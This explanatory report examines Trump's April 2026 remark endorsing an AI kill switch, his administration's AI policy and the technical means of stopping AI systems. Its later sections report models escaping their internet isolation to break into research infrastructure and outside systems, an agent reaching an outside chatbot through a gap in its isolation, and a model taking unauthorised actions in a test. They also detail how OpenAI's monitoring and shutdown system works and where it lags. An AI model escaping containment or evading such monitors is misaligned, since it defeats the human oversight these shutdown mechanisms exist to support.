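# Trump's April 2026 remark on an AI kill switch and his administration's AI policy

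## What Trump said on 15 April 2026 and why he was asked

On 15 April 2026, Fox Business broadcast an interview in which President Donald Trump agreed that there should be a "kill switch" for some AI agents. An AI kill switch lets people promptly stop an AI system from running or acting. An AI agent is an AI system that takes actions through software, such as running code or moving money, rather than only answering questions. The subject came up because a week earlier the Treasury secretary and the head of the central bank had warned bank chiefs about a new AI model that was unusually good at breaking into computers. Over the next six months, the White House, members of Congress and the governor of California took up measures on restraining or stopping AI systems, some far more specific than anything Trump said that day.

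### The exchange

Maria Bartiromo, host of *Mornings with Maria*, recorded the interview with Trump on Tuesday 14 April, according to the Reuters report *Trump backs government AI safeguards in banking system, acknowledges risks* (Chiacu and Heavey, 2026). The wording below comes from Senate Democrats' transcript, *President Trump Speaks with Maria Bartiromo on Her Fox Business Show* (2026). Most of the interview was about the war with Iran, the economy and Trump's quarrel with Jerome Powell, then chair of the Federal Reserve, the US central bank. AI came up three times.

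Trump first spoke of AI as a rivalry with China. He said the United States was ahead and credited his decision to let technology companies build their own power plants.

Bartiromo later returned to AI, calling it an important question for her audience. She cited reports that Powell and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had called an emergency meeting with the major banks over a model from the company Anthropic. She said the worry was that "bad actors" would hack into banks faster than the banks could respond, and asked Trump whether he saw a systemic threat. "Not systemic, we'll work it out," he answered. He said that AI had some bad aspects but mostly good ones, such as cures for diseases, and added that "we have to be careful with it". He then turned to Powell and the cost of renovating the Federal Reserve's building, and they discussed Powell for some time.

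When Bartiromo returned to "close the loop on AI", she asked whether, in a worst case, the technology could undermine confidence in the banking system. "Yeah, probably," Trump said, though he thought it could also make banking better, safer and more secure. She then asked two questions together: whether government should have some safeguards, and "Should there be a kill switch for some of these AI agents?"

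Trump replied, "There should be but let me say we're leading in AI." He went on to say that America was ahead of China "by a lot", that companies were building plants on a scale nobody had imagined, that AI would be bigger than the internet, and that a technology at this stage always had difficulties. He ended by saying that AI could make banking much safer and more efficient. Bartiromo's next question was about the midterm elections.

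Bartiromo supplied the term "kill switch" and was also the first to mention "AI agents". Trump's three-word assent, "There should be", grammatically answers her second question, which begins "Should there be". He may have meant it to answer the first as well, but he never said that government should do anything.

His earlier answers are also hard to reconcile. Trump denied that there was a systemic threat, then granted that a loss of public confidence in banks was probably possible. In finance, a systemic threat is one that can spread from a single institution to the whole system, and a loss of confidence is a classic way for that to happen. He may have been using "systemic" loosely, but he had already partly accepted Bartiromo's worry before she raised the kill switch.

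### Mythos and the bank meeting

The model behind her questions was Claude Mythos Preview, usually shortened to Mythos, which Anthropic announced on 7 April. It was a general-purpose frontier model, meaning it was among the most capable AI models at the time. Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026) wrote in *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview’s cybersecurity capabilities* that Anthropic had not explicitly trained it to break into software, and that the skill came from general improvements in coding, reasoning and autonomy.

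Carlini and colleagues used Mythos as an agent. They put a program and its source code in a container cut off from the internet, gave Mythos a short instruction to find a security flaw, and left it to work. It read the code, identified possible weaknesses, ran the program to test them, and wrote up what it found with a demonstration attack. Many copies ran at once, each on a different file, and a final copy checked whether each reported flaw was real and interesting.

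Mythos far outperformed Anthropic's previous best model, Claude Opus 4.6. Given flaws in one version of the Firefox browser, Opus 4.6 had produced a working exploit (an attack that uses a flaw) twice in several hundred attempts, while Mythos produced 181. Anthropic engineers with no formal security training asked Mythos for an attack in the evening and found a complete one the next morning. *Project Glasswing* (2026), Anthropic's announcement of 7 April, reported that Mythos had found thousands of serious flaws unknown to the software's developers, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One had been in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, for 27 years. Another was in a line of code in video software that automated testing tools had run five million times without detecting the flaw.

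Outsiders could check little of this at the time. More than 99% of the flaws were still unrepaired, so Anthropic withheld the details, though contractors who reviewed 198 of the model's reports by hand gave exactly the same severity rating as the model in 89% of cases. The best independent evidence came from *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, by the AI Security Institute, a British government body. The institute had built a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, from reconnaissance to full takeover, which it estimated would take a person 20 hours. Mythos was the first model to finish it, in three of ten attempts, and completed an average of 22 steps, compared with 16 for Opus 4.6. But the simulated network had no defenders, and the model was not penalised for setting off alarms. The institute concluded that Mythos could attack small, weakly defended networks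 once it had gained access, but could not tell whether it could do the same to well-defended ones. A large bank is presumably well defended, although Chiacu and Heavey reported that experts were particularly worried about banks' ageing technology. In a later round of tests, a newer version of Mythos finished the same attack in six of ten attempts and completed a second simulated network that the first version had not.

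Anthropic did not put Mythos on general sale. It gave access to eleven partner organisations, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and the bank JPMorgan Chase, and to more than 40 others that build or maintain critical software, so that they could find and repair flaws before other models reached the same level. In its *System Card* (2026), a public account of how it tested the model, Anthropic explained that it limited access because the skills that help a defender find a flaw help an attacker just as much, and broad access could speed up attacks. It added that its safety policy, the Responsible Scaling Policy, had not required the decision.

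Kevin Hassett, director of the White House's National Economic Council, described the same decision differently. Bloomberg's *Bessent Urgently Summons Bank CEOs Over Anthropic’s New AI* (2026) reports that he told Fox News on 10 April that the government's steps included Anthropic's agreement to hold the model back "until our officials have figured everything out". In its documents, Anthropic mentions continuing discussions with US officials and presents the choice as its own. Both accounts could be true, and neither describes a government order, so the only restriction on Mythos in the week of the interview was one that Anthropic had adopted itself, perhaps with encouragement.

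The bank meeting took place on the day of the announcement, at the Treasury's headquarters in Washington. Anonymous sources told Bloomberg that Bessent and Powell had arranged it at short notice to make sure that banks knew of the risks from Mythos and similar models and were defending their systems. The heads of Citigroup, Morgan Stanley, Bank of America, Wells Fargo and Goldman Sachs were among those summoned; Jamie Dimon of JPMorgan could not attend. *A Procedural Framework for Frontier-AI Cyber Risk Convenings*, a post on the regulation blog Notice & Comment, also counts five chief executives, all from banks that regulators class as systemically important.

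Hassett confirmed the meeting on the record but played it down. He said the bankers were already in town that day and Bessent had explained the cyber risks to them, according to Claims Journal's *Bessent, Powell Warned Bank CEOs About Anthropic Model Risks, Sources Say* (2026). Some of Bloomberg's sources took Powell's presence as a sign that the concern was systemic, a word Trump rejected a week later, and had nothing to do with the administration's separate dispute with Anthropic. The Pentagon had labelled the company a supply-chain risk, and Anthropic was contesting the label in court. Canada's central bank met its own major lenders about Mythos on 10 April.

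Bloomberg's account of the Washington meeting is about warning banks and protecting their systems, and does not mention shutting down a model. Bartiromo raised that idea in her question, but it only partly addresses the danger she had described, which was criminals using AI to rob or disrupt banks. A kill switch can stop such an attack if the model runs on the servers of a company that notices the misuse and is willing to cut the customer off. It helps much less when the attackers have their own copy of a model on their own machines.

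A kill switch more naturally suits a different danger, that an agent does something harmful without being asked to, but nobody raised this in the interview. In February, before letting its staff use an early version of Mythos widely, Anthropic held a 24-hour review to check that the model would not damage internal systems. In the system card, Anthropic called Mythos its best-behaved model so far, but warned that on the rare occasions when such a capable model did misbehave, its actions could be "very concerning".

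The restriction on Mythos was short-lived. On 2 June, Anthropic extended access to about 150 more organisations, and its *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) reported that the first partners had found over 10,000 serious flaws. A week later, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026), the company released Fable 5, a model of the same class, for general use, with safeguards meant to stop ordinary users from hacking infrastructure.

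### From three words to an endorsement

Bloomberg's *Trump Threatens to Fire Powell If He Doesn’t Exit Fed* (2026) treated the threat to Powell as the main news from the interview. Others focused on Trump's answer about AI, which they increasingly exaggerated as they repeated it.

Reuters stayed fairly close to the transcript. Chiacu and Heavey combined Bartiromo's two questions, so Trump appeared to be answering whether government should have safeguards, such as a kill switch. They left out "some of these AI agents" and ended the quotation before the "but". They wrote in the headline that Trump backed government safeguards in the banking system. That is a fair inference from the conversation, but he did not state a view about government. They also reported his praise for what AI could do for banks.

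Business Today (2026), an Indian magazine working from the Reuters report, departed further from the transcript. It wrote that Trump supported governments being able to "control or shut down AI" to prevent risks or misuse. In the transcript, he does not mention governments, a general power to control AI, or what such a power would be for. The magazine also presented "Yeah, probably" as his reply to whether AI could be trusted in banking. Bartiromo had actually asked whether AI could undermine confidence in banks, so the magazine reversed the meaning of his answer.

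The Future of Life Institute, a think tank that campaigns against extreme risks from AI, gave the most ambitious reading of Trump's remark. In *FLI’s President and CEO on Trump’s support for an AI ‘kill switch’* (2026), published on 16 April, its head Anthony Aguirre called Trump "exactly right" and said that advanced AI systems need a robust off-switch so that humans never lose control of them. Aguirre argued that software safety measures would not be enough for systems far more capable than people, which his institute thinks nobody should build, and that the off-switch should therefore be in the chips that run AI. He compared it to the security hardware that lets an owner remotely shut down a stolen iPhone, and said that his institute had built prototypes.

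Aguirre's argument may be sound, but none of it is in Trump's answer. Bartiromo had asked about some agents and about thieves in banks, whereas Aguirre was writing about human control over all advanced AI. As an advocate, Aguirre had good reason to claim the president's support, and he made it clear enough that the argument was his own. The Future of Life Institute's monthly newsletter, *Mythos rattles Washington, Wall St., and Westminster*, then reduced this to "Trump endorses an AI kill switch", and readers who learned of the remark there could not have known how little Trump had said.

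Sceptics of the idea exaggerated the remark less, but still slanted it. The Oxford academic Woods (2026) wrote in *Living Without an AI Kill Switch* on 29 April that even Trump, an "enthusiastic deregulator", had "conceded" the need for one. "Conceded" implies reluctance, but the transcript shows little sign of it, as he agrees at once and changes the subject. Woods was mainly criticising the switch itself, because she doubted that such a simple solution had ever existed. She wanted governments to prepare for attacks together and to make developers pass independent safety audits before anyone could buy or use their models.

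### What the answer settles and what it leaves open

Trump said yes when asked whether there should be a kill switch for some AI agents. That answer would be hard to reconcile with a later claim that he opposed the idea in principle, but it commits him to very little else. He announced no plan, gave no instruction and promised nothing by any date.

"Kill switch" can mean very different things, which is part of the difficulty. Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026) describes Agent Kill Switch, a product from the Salesforce-owned software company MuleSoft. It lets an operator halt a single request, a session, one agent or, in an emergency, a whole company account, and then blocks the credentials (passwords and digital keys) that the agent needs for its work. The article also covers a 2024 proposal from the Center for a New American Security, a Washington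 think tank, for AI chips that would run only with valid authorisation. Whoever grants that authorisation could cut off an AI system's computing power. Someone could support letting a business stop its own software but strongly oppose this kind of control over chips, or the reverse.

Such schemes can differ in five ways: which company or agency has to build the switch or carry out the shutdown; what is shut off, such as one agent, every copy of a model or a data centre; who may order the shutdown; what has to happen first; and what happens to anyone who refuses. The table compares Trump's answer, Aguirre's reading of it and the MuleSoft product on these points.

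| | Trump's answer, in Senate Democrats' transcript | Aguirre's version, from the Future of Life Institute | MuleSoft's product, as Axios describes it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who must act | Not stated | Chip makers such as NVIDIA, and AI developers | The business that runs the agents |
| What is shut off | "Some of these AI agents", in Bartiromo's words | AI models, through the chips they run on | A request, a session, an agent or a company account |
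| Who may order it | Not stated | Not stated | An operator |
| On what trigger | Not stated; the talk had been of attacks on banks | "If needed", to keep humans in control | The operator's judgement; an emergency for a whole account |
| With what compulsion | None | None specified | None; businesses choose whether to buy it |

Trump's answer fills only one row, and only because he accepted a phrase from the question. He also didn't say which agents he meant, and Bartiromo's "these" is unclear. It could mean agents that run on Mythos, agents that work inside banks, or agents that criminals use to attack banks. A switch for agents inside banks could be ordinary office software, but switching off criminals' agents would require the power to get into a stranger's computer.

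The middle column also has gaps. Aguirre had thought about hardware far more than Trump had, but he still did not say in his statement who would have authority to use the off-switch. That is the most political of the five questions, because whoever can halt a bank's agents or a leading company's model has considerable power over that business.

Trump's televised answer had no legal force. An executive order, which is a written instruction to the executive branch, can direct agencies but cannot by itself create new statutory duties for private companies. To get an AI developer to build or use a kill switch, Trump would have needed authority under an existing law, a new law from Congress, or the company's consent.

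## The administration's AI policy before the remark

By April 2026, Trump's administration had spent fifteen months removing federal AI policies and trying to stop the states from making their own. It had also kept a government body that tested AI models, and it had called for research into keeping AI systems under human control. Neither Trump's administration nor Joe Biden's had given anyone the power to order an AI system shut down.

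### Trump's warning in 2024

Trump had sounded much more worried about AI when he discussed it with Maria Bartiromo two years earlier, as a candidate. He called it "maybe the most dangerous thing out there of anything" because there was "no real solution", according to The Washington Times (2024). He wanted something done quickly.

He gave the example of an advertisement in which someone had faked a speech of him promoting a product he had never endorsed. He complained that even experts could not tell such fakes from real speeches, and called this a tremendous problem for security. A week earlier, people in New Hampshire had received automated calls that imitated Biden's voice and told them not to vote.

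In 2024, Trump mainly feared that people would use AI to deceive others. The newspaper quotes nothing from him about AI systems acting on their own, and a kill switch does little about a fake video that people have already copied. He did not say, then or in 2026, what should be done or who should do it. But the interview shows that he was already uneasy about AI before Mythos.

### The end of Biden's reporting rules

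The main federal measure on advanced AI was then the White House's *Executive Order 14110* (2023), which Biden signed on 30 October 2023. Under an existing statute, the Defense Production Act, he told the Commerce Department to require reports from the developers of the most powerful models. Developers had to describe their training plans, how they kept intruders out of the training process, who held a model's weights (the numbers that determine what it produces), and how they protected those weights. They also had to hand over the results of red-team tests, in which testers attack a model to find its flaws. Owners of very large computing clusters had to report where these were and how powerful they were.

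Biden called these models "dual-use foundation models", meaning large general-purpose models that could seriously threaten security. He gave three examples of the threat: helping non-experts make chemical, biological or nuclear weapons, automatically finding and exploiting software flaws across many targets, and evading human control by deception. Mythos fits the second example closely, and the third is the danger people usually have in mind when they call for a kill switch. It is less certain that Anthropic would have had to report on Mythos, because until the Commerce Department set its own criteria, the duty to report depended on the computing power used to train a model rather than on its abilities. The duty covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations (a one followed by 26 zeros), with a lower threshold for models trained mainly on biological sequences.

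The reports would only have given the government information. Biden did not require developers to get permission before they trained or released a model, and he did not claim a power to make them withdraw one. Under his order, companies had to report "on an ongoing basis", and until the government published guidance on testing, they had to report only the results of tests they had chosen to run. PPC Land (2026), a news site for the marketing industry, therefore overstates the order when it says companies had to run safety tests and share the results before release.

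Most of the order instructed federal agencies. AGORA, a Georgetown University archive of AI policy documents, classes it as applying mainly to government rather than to private companies (*Executive Order on the Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use*, 2023). One instruction gave the Treasury 150 days to publish advice for financial institutions on managing AI-related cyber risks, the subject Bessent summoned the bankers to discuss in April 2026.

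Trump revoked Biden's AI order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office. The White House's *Initial Rescissions of Harmful Executive Orders and Actions* (2025) lists it 59th of 78 orders and memoranda from the Biden years. Trump's stated reasons there concerned diversity programmes, immigration, climate policy and regulation in general, and he mentioned AI only in the title of Biden's order. PPC Land quotes the administration as objecting elsewhere to "onerous and unnecessary government control over the development of AI".

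The revocation withdrew Biden's instruction to the Commerce Department, but it did not automatically cancel what agencies had already done under his order. Three days later, in the White House's *Executive Order 14179* (2025), Trump told his advisers to review those actions and told agencies to suspend, revise or rescind any that conflicted with a new policy to "sustain and enhance America's global AI dominance". Where agencies could not do this immediately, they had to grant every exemption the law allowed in the meantime. Trump also gave his advisers 180 days to write an action plan, but put no duty on AI companies. He listed human flourishing, economic competitiveness and national security as purposes of AI dominance, but did not mention testing models or keeping them under control.

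A related emergency power remained in force. In a March 2025 letter to Congress, Trump confirmed that the national emergency over cyberattacks, dating from 2015, was still in effect. Biden had relied on it for a part of his order that would have required American cloud companies to report foreigners who trained large models on their machines. The emergency lets the government block the property of people who carry out serious cyberattacks. The government could use this power against the assets of the bank hackers Bartiromo described, but not against the AI they use.

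### Vance's speech and the renamed testing body

Vice President JD Vance gave the policy its best-known statement on 11 February 2025, at an international AI summit in Paris. He told the audience he had come to talk about AI opportunity, not AI safety, which had been the title of an earlier conference in the series. He argued that excessive regulation "could kill a transformative industry just as it's taking off" (Roll Call transcript, *JD Vance Addresses the AI Action Summit in Paris*, 2025). He thought that restricting AI's development would also unfairly help established companies, and he was glad to hear a "deregulatory flavor" in the summit's conversations. He also said that nobody would win the AI future by "hand-wringing about safety" (The Spectator, *JD Vance’s full speech on AI and the EU*).

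Vance did qualify this. *Vance Outlines an Open, Forward-Looking AI Agenda* (Hodges, 2025), an approving opinion article, quotes him acknowledging that not all concerns about safety "go out the window". He objected to "excessive" regulation and an "overly precautionary" regime, and both phrases leave room for some rules without indicating which. The speech had no legal effect, so how the administration treated the government's own AI safety work is a better guide to what he meant.

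Biden's administration set up an AI Safety Institute in the Commerce Department in 2023. On 3 June 2025, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick announced that he was turning it into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). In the Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025), he said that people had used "censorship and regulations" under the guise of national security, and promised that such standards would no longer limit innovators. He also directed CAISI to resist "burdensome and unnecessary" regulation of American technology by foreign governments.

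But CAISI kept testing models. Lutnick told it to make voluntary agreements with AI developers and to lead unclassified tests of AI capabilities that might threaten national security. He asked it to focus on "demonstrable risks", naming cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons. MacKenzie, in *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*, a post for the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, presents this as the institute's core mission continuing under a new name. That is broadly fair for cyber and weapons risks, but Lutnick did not name loss of human control, which Biden had included in his definition of a dangerous model.

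CAISI also could not require developers to sign agreements or stop them from releasing a model that did badly in testing. It signed further agreements with developers in May 2026, after Trump's remark.

### The AI Action Plan

On 23 July 2025, the White House published *Winning the Race*, the action plan that Trump had ordered. The plan makes recommendations to federal agencies and does not bind private companies. The Wilson Center's *America's AI Action Plan After One Year* (2026) counts 103 recommendations. According to Time, Trump announced at the launch a policy of doing "whatever it takes to lead the world in artificial intelligence".

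The opening chapter of the White House's *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025), as preserved in AGORA, is firmly deregulatory. It called AI "far too important to smother in bureaucracy at this early stage". It told agencies to find and repeal rules that needlessly hinder AI, and to review consumer-protection cases opened under Biden in case they burdened innovation. Agencies were also to consider a state's AI rules when awarding AI-related funding, and to give less where those rules might make the money less effective. The plan encouraged open-weight models, which are hard to switch off because anyone can download and modify them, and left the decision to release one to its developer.

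Other parts of the plan do not fit the deregulatory label well. The White House admitted that technologists often could not explain why a frontier model had produced a particular output, and that this made such systems hard to predict. It therefore recommended a research programme under DARPA, the Pentagon's advanced research agency, on interpretability (working out how a model arrives at its outputs), "AI control systems", and robustness against attack. The House Science Committee's *Advancing America's AI Action Plan* (2026), a briefing for a January 2026 hearing, defines AI control as making sure that AI systems stay under human control, which is also the purpose of a kill switch.

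However, the White House wanted this research because better control would let the government use AI for more things. Armed forces, for example, cannot easily rely on a system whose behaviour they cannot predict. A research programme also does not oblige any company to install what the researchers invent.

Nine months before Anthropic announced Mythos, the White House warned that the most powerful AI systems might soon create new national security risks, listing cyberattacks first. It wanted CAISI to test frontier models for these risks "in partnership with frontier AI developers". CAISI worked through voluntary agreements, so the tests required the developers' consent.

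The closest thing to an emergency measure was a chapter on incident response, meaning what an organisation does when a system fails or is attacked. The White House wanted standards and equipment for teams that would respond to AI failures and minimise the damage to critical services. It also wanted the government's existing instructions for cyber incidents to cover AI. A response team might well decide to turn off a failing AI system, but the White House did not propose giving anyone the power to order a private company to do so.

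It did suggest using location features in advanced AI chips to keep them out of hostile countries. Aguirre's proposed off-switch would be in the same hardware, though locating a chip interferes far less with its owner than disabling it.

To guard against biological weapons, the White House recommended requiring every scientific institution that receives federal money to buy synthetic DNA from suppliers that screen both orders and customers. It wanted this requirement enforced rather than taken on trust. The recommendation suggests that the administration was willing to impose mandatory rules when they were narrow and addressed a specific danger. It is weaker evidence of what the administration did, because by late August 2026 the Wilson Center could find no new government-wide rule with the enforcement the White House had called for.

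Groups that want stronger AI safeguards liked these parts of the plan. Americans for Responsible Innovation described them as forward-thinking policies that would increase oversight while maintaining America's lead. The Institute for Law & AI, a legal research group, thought all three of the plan's interpretability recommendations seemed useful for the security of frontier AI.

The Wilson Center judged that by 27 August 2026 the administration had produced a finished public result for seven of the 103 recommendations and had partly carried out another 54, but it could not verify 33 from public records. CAISI had published tests of several models, including the Chinese company DeepSeek's, but public records did not show how agencies used the results.

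### The campaign against state AI laws

The administration went furthest in trying to stop other governments from regulating AI, above all the American states. Congress can override state law with federal law, which is called preemption. In 2025, Republicans tried to do this for AI in Trump's tax and spending bill. Inside Privacy, a blog by lawyers at the firm Covington, describes how the proposal changed in Congress. The House passed a ten-year moratorium on state AI regulation. Senate rules don't allow this sort of bill to include provisions that are mainly about something other than the budget, so Senator Ted Cruz of Texas turned the ban into a funding condition, under which a state would have to pause its AI regulation to remain eligible for additional federal broadband money.

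The opponents included 40 state attorneys general and 17 Republican governors. Cruz then made a deal with another opponent, Senator Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee, to cut the pause to five years and exempt certain state laws. In WCCB Charlotte's *Senate strikes AI provision from GOP bill after uproar from the states*, Cruz recalls that Trump called this version "a terrific agreement" when they spoke the night before.

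The deal collapsed during a 27-hour voting session. On 1 July 2025, the Senate voted 99–1 for Blackburn's amendment removing the moratorium, according to Reuters' *US Senate strikes AI regulation ban from Trump megabill* (2025). Only Thom Tillis of North Carolina voted against it. The count overstates opposition to the idea, since Cruz must have voted with the majority after his compromise failed. The state laws stayed in place, and Trump signed the bill without the moratorium on 4 July.

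He then acted without Congress. On 11 December 2025, he signed Executive Order 14365, which set up a process for identifying state AI policies that the administration might challenge and tied that process to decisions about federal grants. In January 2026, the Justice Department created an AI Litigation Task Force whose sole job, according to the Wilson Center, was to challenge state AI laws that the administration considered inconsistent with its policy. These measures did not strike down any state law, which would take an act of Congress or a court ruling, but they meant that a state with strict AI rules risked being sued and losing federal money. The threat to grants resembled the broadband condition that the Senate had removed five months before the order.

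In March 2026, the administration went back to Congress with its National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence, a request for legislation that did not itself change any law. The administration asked for a national AI standard that would displace some state AI laws but leave states their powers over matters such as child protection, zoning, procurement and public services. It also asked Congress to protect children, prevent censorship, address data centres' effects on local communities, make it easier to test new AI products, and train workers. The Wilson Center mentions no request for an emergency power over AI systems. Depending on its wording, a national standard could have prevented a state from requiring its own kill switch, which is one reason California's later order on the subject matters.

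### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

The administration was much more willing to pressure an AI company when the government was the customer. In late February 2026, the Pentagon labeled Anthropic a supply-chain risk because the company would not drop its restrictions on using its models for mass surveillance of Americans and for fully autonomous lethal weapons. Anthropic sued, and in late March a federal judge blocked the label, ruling that the Pentagon had retaliated against the company in violation of the First Amendment, according to PPC Land.

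The dispute shows that the executive branch could put heavy pressure on a single developer without any new law. It is poor evidence about kill switches, though, because the Pentagon wanted fewer limits on its use of AI and Anthropic wanted to keep them. The ruling also showed that a court may undo such pressure.

Trump had already used the government's purchasing power to influence AI models. On the day the action plan was released, he signed an order telling agencies to buy only language models that met standards of truth-seeking and ideological neutrality, according to the House Science Committee. Agencies could also require a reliable way to shut down any AI agent they buy. They could do this without an act of Congress, but it would not protect a bank that bought its agents from other suppliers.

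Even during the dispute, Anthropic was telling the government about its new model, Mythos. The Wilson Center cites people involved in White House discussions in March who recalled the company's leaders calling it an "unstoppable weapon". If they remembered correctly, Anthropic gave some officials a very strong warning weeks before Bartiromo's interview, though no reporting rule required it to.

### Did the remark contradict the policy?

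There is a good case that Trump's remark contradicted his administration's earlier policy. An official could not sensibly order a shutdown without knowing which models exist, what they can do and who is running them. Biden's reporting rules would have supplied some of that information, but Trump withdrew them on his first day. Vance's argument in Paris also counts against a government kill switch. If filing reports burdens a young industry, the risk that an official might turn off a company's main product is a far greater burden, and investors would surely notice. The administration was also threatening to sue states over AI laws, some of which might have required much less of developers than a kill switch would.

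The argument that Trump's remark did not contradict this policy rests on the wording of the same documents. His officials objected to "onerous", "excessive" and "overly precautionary" rules, but not to all rules. In the AGORA text of the action plan, the White House accepted that states could pass "prudent laws that are not unduly restrictive to innovation". It worried about AI-assisted cyberattacks, considered human control, planned for AI failures and was willing to make DNA screening compulsory. An emergency safeguard could be consistent with these positions because, outside an emergency, it would not stop companies from training, selling or improving AI systems.

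This second reading shows that the administration had left room for a kill switch, but not that anyone in it was planning one. For private AI models, the plan relied on research or on the developer's cooperation, and its one clearly compulsory safeguard concerned DNA. Even before anyone used an emergency switch, the company would have to build it, test it and protect it from hackers, and the government would have to keep watch for the emergency.

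Whether a kill switch would conflict with the administration's earlier policy therefore depends largely on who controls it. Switches that AI companies and their customers install and use at their own discretion would not conflict with anything the administration had done. A switch that officials could use against a company's wishes would be a much sharper change, since it would need new legal authority and probably some of the reporting that Trump had abolished. His answer to Bartiromo does not favour either version, and he moved straight on to America's lead in AI, the main theme of his policy since January 2025.

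Later observers disagreed about how far he had moved. PPC Land described the order on voluntary testing that Trump signed in June 2026 as a "full circle" back to Biden's approach. It also cites Matthew Ferren of the Council on Foreign Relations, a foreign-policy think tank, who saw the administration as trying to keep its deregulatory stance while facing the new cyber risks of models such as Mythos. Ferren's description fits the policy in April better. On the day of the broadcast, the administration had not restored any of the rules it had revoked, and none of its policies required the developer of a model like Mythos to tell the government about it or to be able to switch it off.

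## What it would take to shut down an advanced AI system

To stop an AI system, people can take away one agent's passwords, halt the output of the model behind it, end the training of a new model, withdraw a model from its customers, cut the power to a data centre or disable the chips inside it. The wider measures stop more unrelated work, and most of them fail if someone else has a copy of the model. Axios reported in September 2026 that companies could turn off individual servers, but that the strongest systems run across many machines and so have no single off switch.

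### Cutting off a single agent

An agent needs access to other software. For example, one that pays invoices needs a login to the payment system, and one that gathers information needs an internet connection. If the operator cancels the login or blocks the connection, the agent can no longer act, even though the model behind it keeps running. *What Trump has said about AI kill switch as Democrats take Congress* (Giella, 2026) counts revoking a system's internet access as one kind of kill switch.

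The business that runs an AI agent usually controls the agent's access, because it issued the login. MuleSoft's Agent Kill Switch works this way, by blocking an agent's credentials. Other agents and other users of the same model can carry on, and a person can often take over the agent's work.

The method fails if the operator has overlooked another of the agent's logins, or if nobody can tell whose agent it is. Giella quotes Representative Josh Gottheimer, a New Jersey Democrat who co-authored a bill on standards for identifying agents, as complaining that "nobody can see them or verify who built them". Once a bank spots a criminal's agent, it can lock the agent out of the bank's accounts, but it cannot stop the agent from attacking other banks.

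### Halting a model's output

A model affects the world only through its output, which may be an answer to a person or a command to another program. Producing that output is called inference. The company that operates the servers can stop running inference for a model, which stops every agent that depends on those servers, regardless of what logins the agent has. It also stops all other work that relies on the model there.

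OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, has built a central shutdown system for its research computers. The system, described in OpenAI's *Control Room*, tracks every research job that uses a model, such as a training run, a test or a team of agents. It halts a job's output within 35 seconds of a decision to stop it.

The Chinese news site 凤凰网's *OpenAI部署“Control Room”控制系统* (2026) describes how OpenAI's system stops a job. Monitoring software reads the model's reasoning and actions and, depending on the risk, either alerts staff or pauses the job itself. To stop a job, the software sends the job's identification number to Control Room. The next time the job requests output, the servers check whether it still has permission and refuse the request. This can take up to 35 seconds because the servers briefly store earlier permissions. OpenAI is trying to make the halt immediate.

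For frontier models, the servers also reject all requests if Control Room breaks down or someone turns it off or tampers with it. An intruder therefore cannot keep a job running by disabling the switch. However, an ordinary fault in Control Room would halt all frontier research at once. A laboratory can tolerate that interruption, but a hospital or bank that relied on a model might not be able to.

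The system was one of the safeguards in OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November 2026. According to the Japanese news site 日本時事新聞 (*OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内*, 2026), OpenAI does not yet trust training alone to make its research models behave safely, so it keeps them off the internet and monitors them. The halt takes place on the servers that run the models, so it works even if a researcher has not written a stop function into a program. This matters for very large jobs, and OpenAI gave the example of 10,000 agents it had set to work together on the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question in mathematics.

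Control Room covers research jobs, while OpenAI has separate arrangements for taking down the services it sells, according to 凤凰网. Control Room also has no effect on a copy of a model running on someone else's machines.

Even on OpenAI's own machines, the 35 seconds begin only when a person or monitoring program triggers the shutdown, so a faster switch would not shorten the time people spend working out what is happening. On 20 September, an agent in training gained limited internet access through a gap in its isolation and sent questions to an outside chatbot. 日本時事新聞 reports that monitoring software detected this within 15 minutes and a person began to review the case three minutes later, but OpenAI took about two and a half hours to stop the job.

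OpenAI had tried to limit that time a month earlier. According to its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), the most serious alerts summon the safety, security and research teams, who are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. If the September alert was one of these, the teams missed the deadline by a wide margin. Axios reports that OpenAI ultimately wants fully automatic shutdowns for severe problems, which would remove the wait but also let a false alarm stop work before anyone had checked it.

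### Stopping a training run

A developer can also stop training a new model. Training adjusts the model's weights step by step, and the developer can end it or pause it and resume later from a saved copy. Only the developer, or a cloud company that supplies its computers, can stop training directly. Customers notice nothing at first, because the models already on sale keep working.

OpenAI did this repeatedly in the summer and autumn of 2026. In July, during an internal cybersecurity test, its models got past the controls that kept them off the internet and broke into parts of OpenAI's research infrastructure and into systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and software. OpenAI then suspended research jobs in which frontier models could run code or use tools with possible internet access, and examined each one before letting it resume.

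On 18 August, OpenAI disclosed a two-week pause in reinforcement learning, or training by trial and reward, for its latest models intended for release. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold. After the September incident, OpenAI again paused training and evaluation of its most capable models, until 1 October, according to 日本時事新聞.

OpenAI wrote that these pauses brought "great cost and delays to frontier research", and estimated that the new monitoring needed about 20% as much computing power as the model output it checked. The pauses also interrupted research on making models safer, although OpenAI moved that work to its more secure systems first. *'A billion deaths'* (Osmonbekov, 2026) reports that Anthropic also temporarily stopped training some unreleased models after its Mythos 5 model took unauthorised actions in a test by Britain's AI Security Institute.

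In each of these cases, the developer chose to stop after seeing the evidence itself. An outside authority would have needed much of the same information to know that a pause was necessary. A pause of this kind delays a dangerous model, but it does not affect one already in use or a rival's training run.

### Withdrawing a model from customers

The clearest example of a commercial model being taken offline on government orders came two months after Trump's interview. At 5:21 p.m. on Friday 12 June 2026, Anthropic received a directive to stop all foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5, according to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026). The ban covered foreigners inside the United States, including Anthropic's foreign employees. The law firm HSF Kramer (2026) reports that the Commerce Department gave the company 90 minutes to comply.

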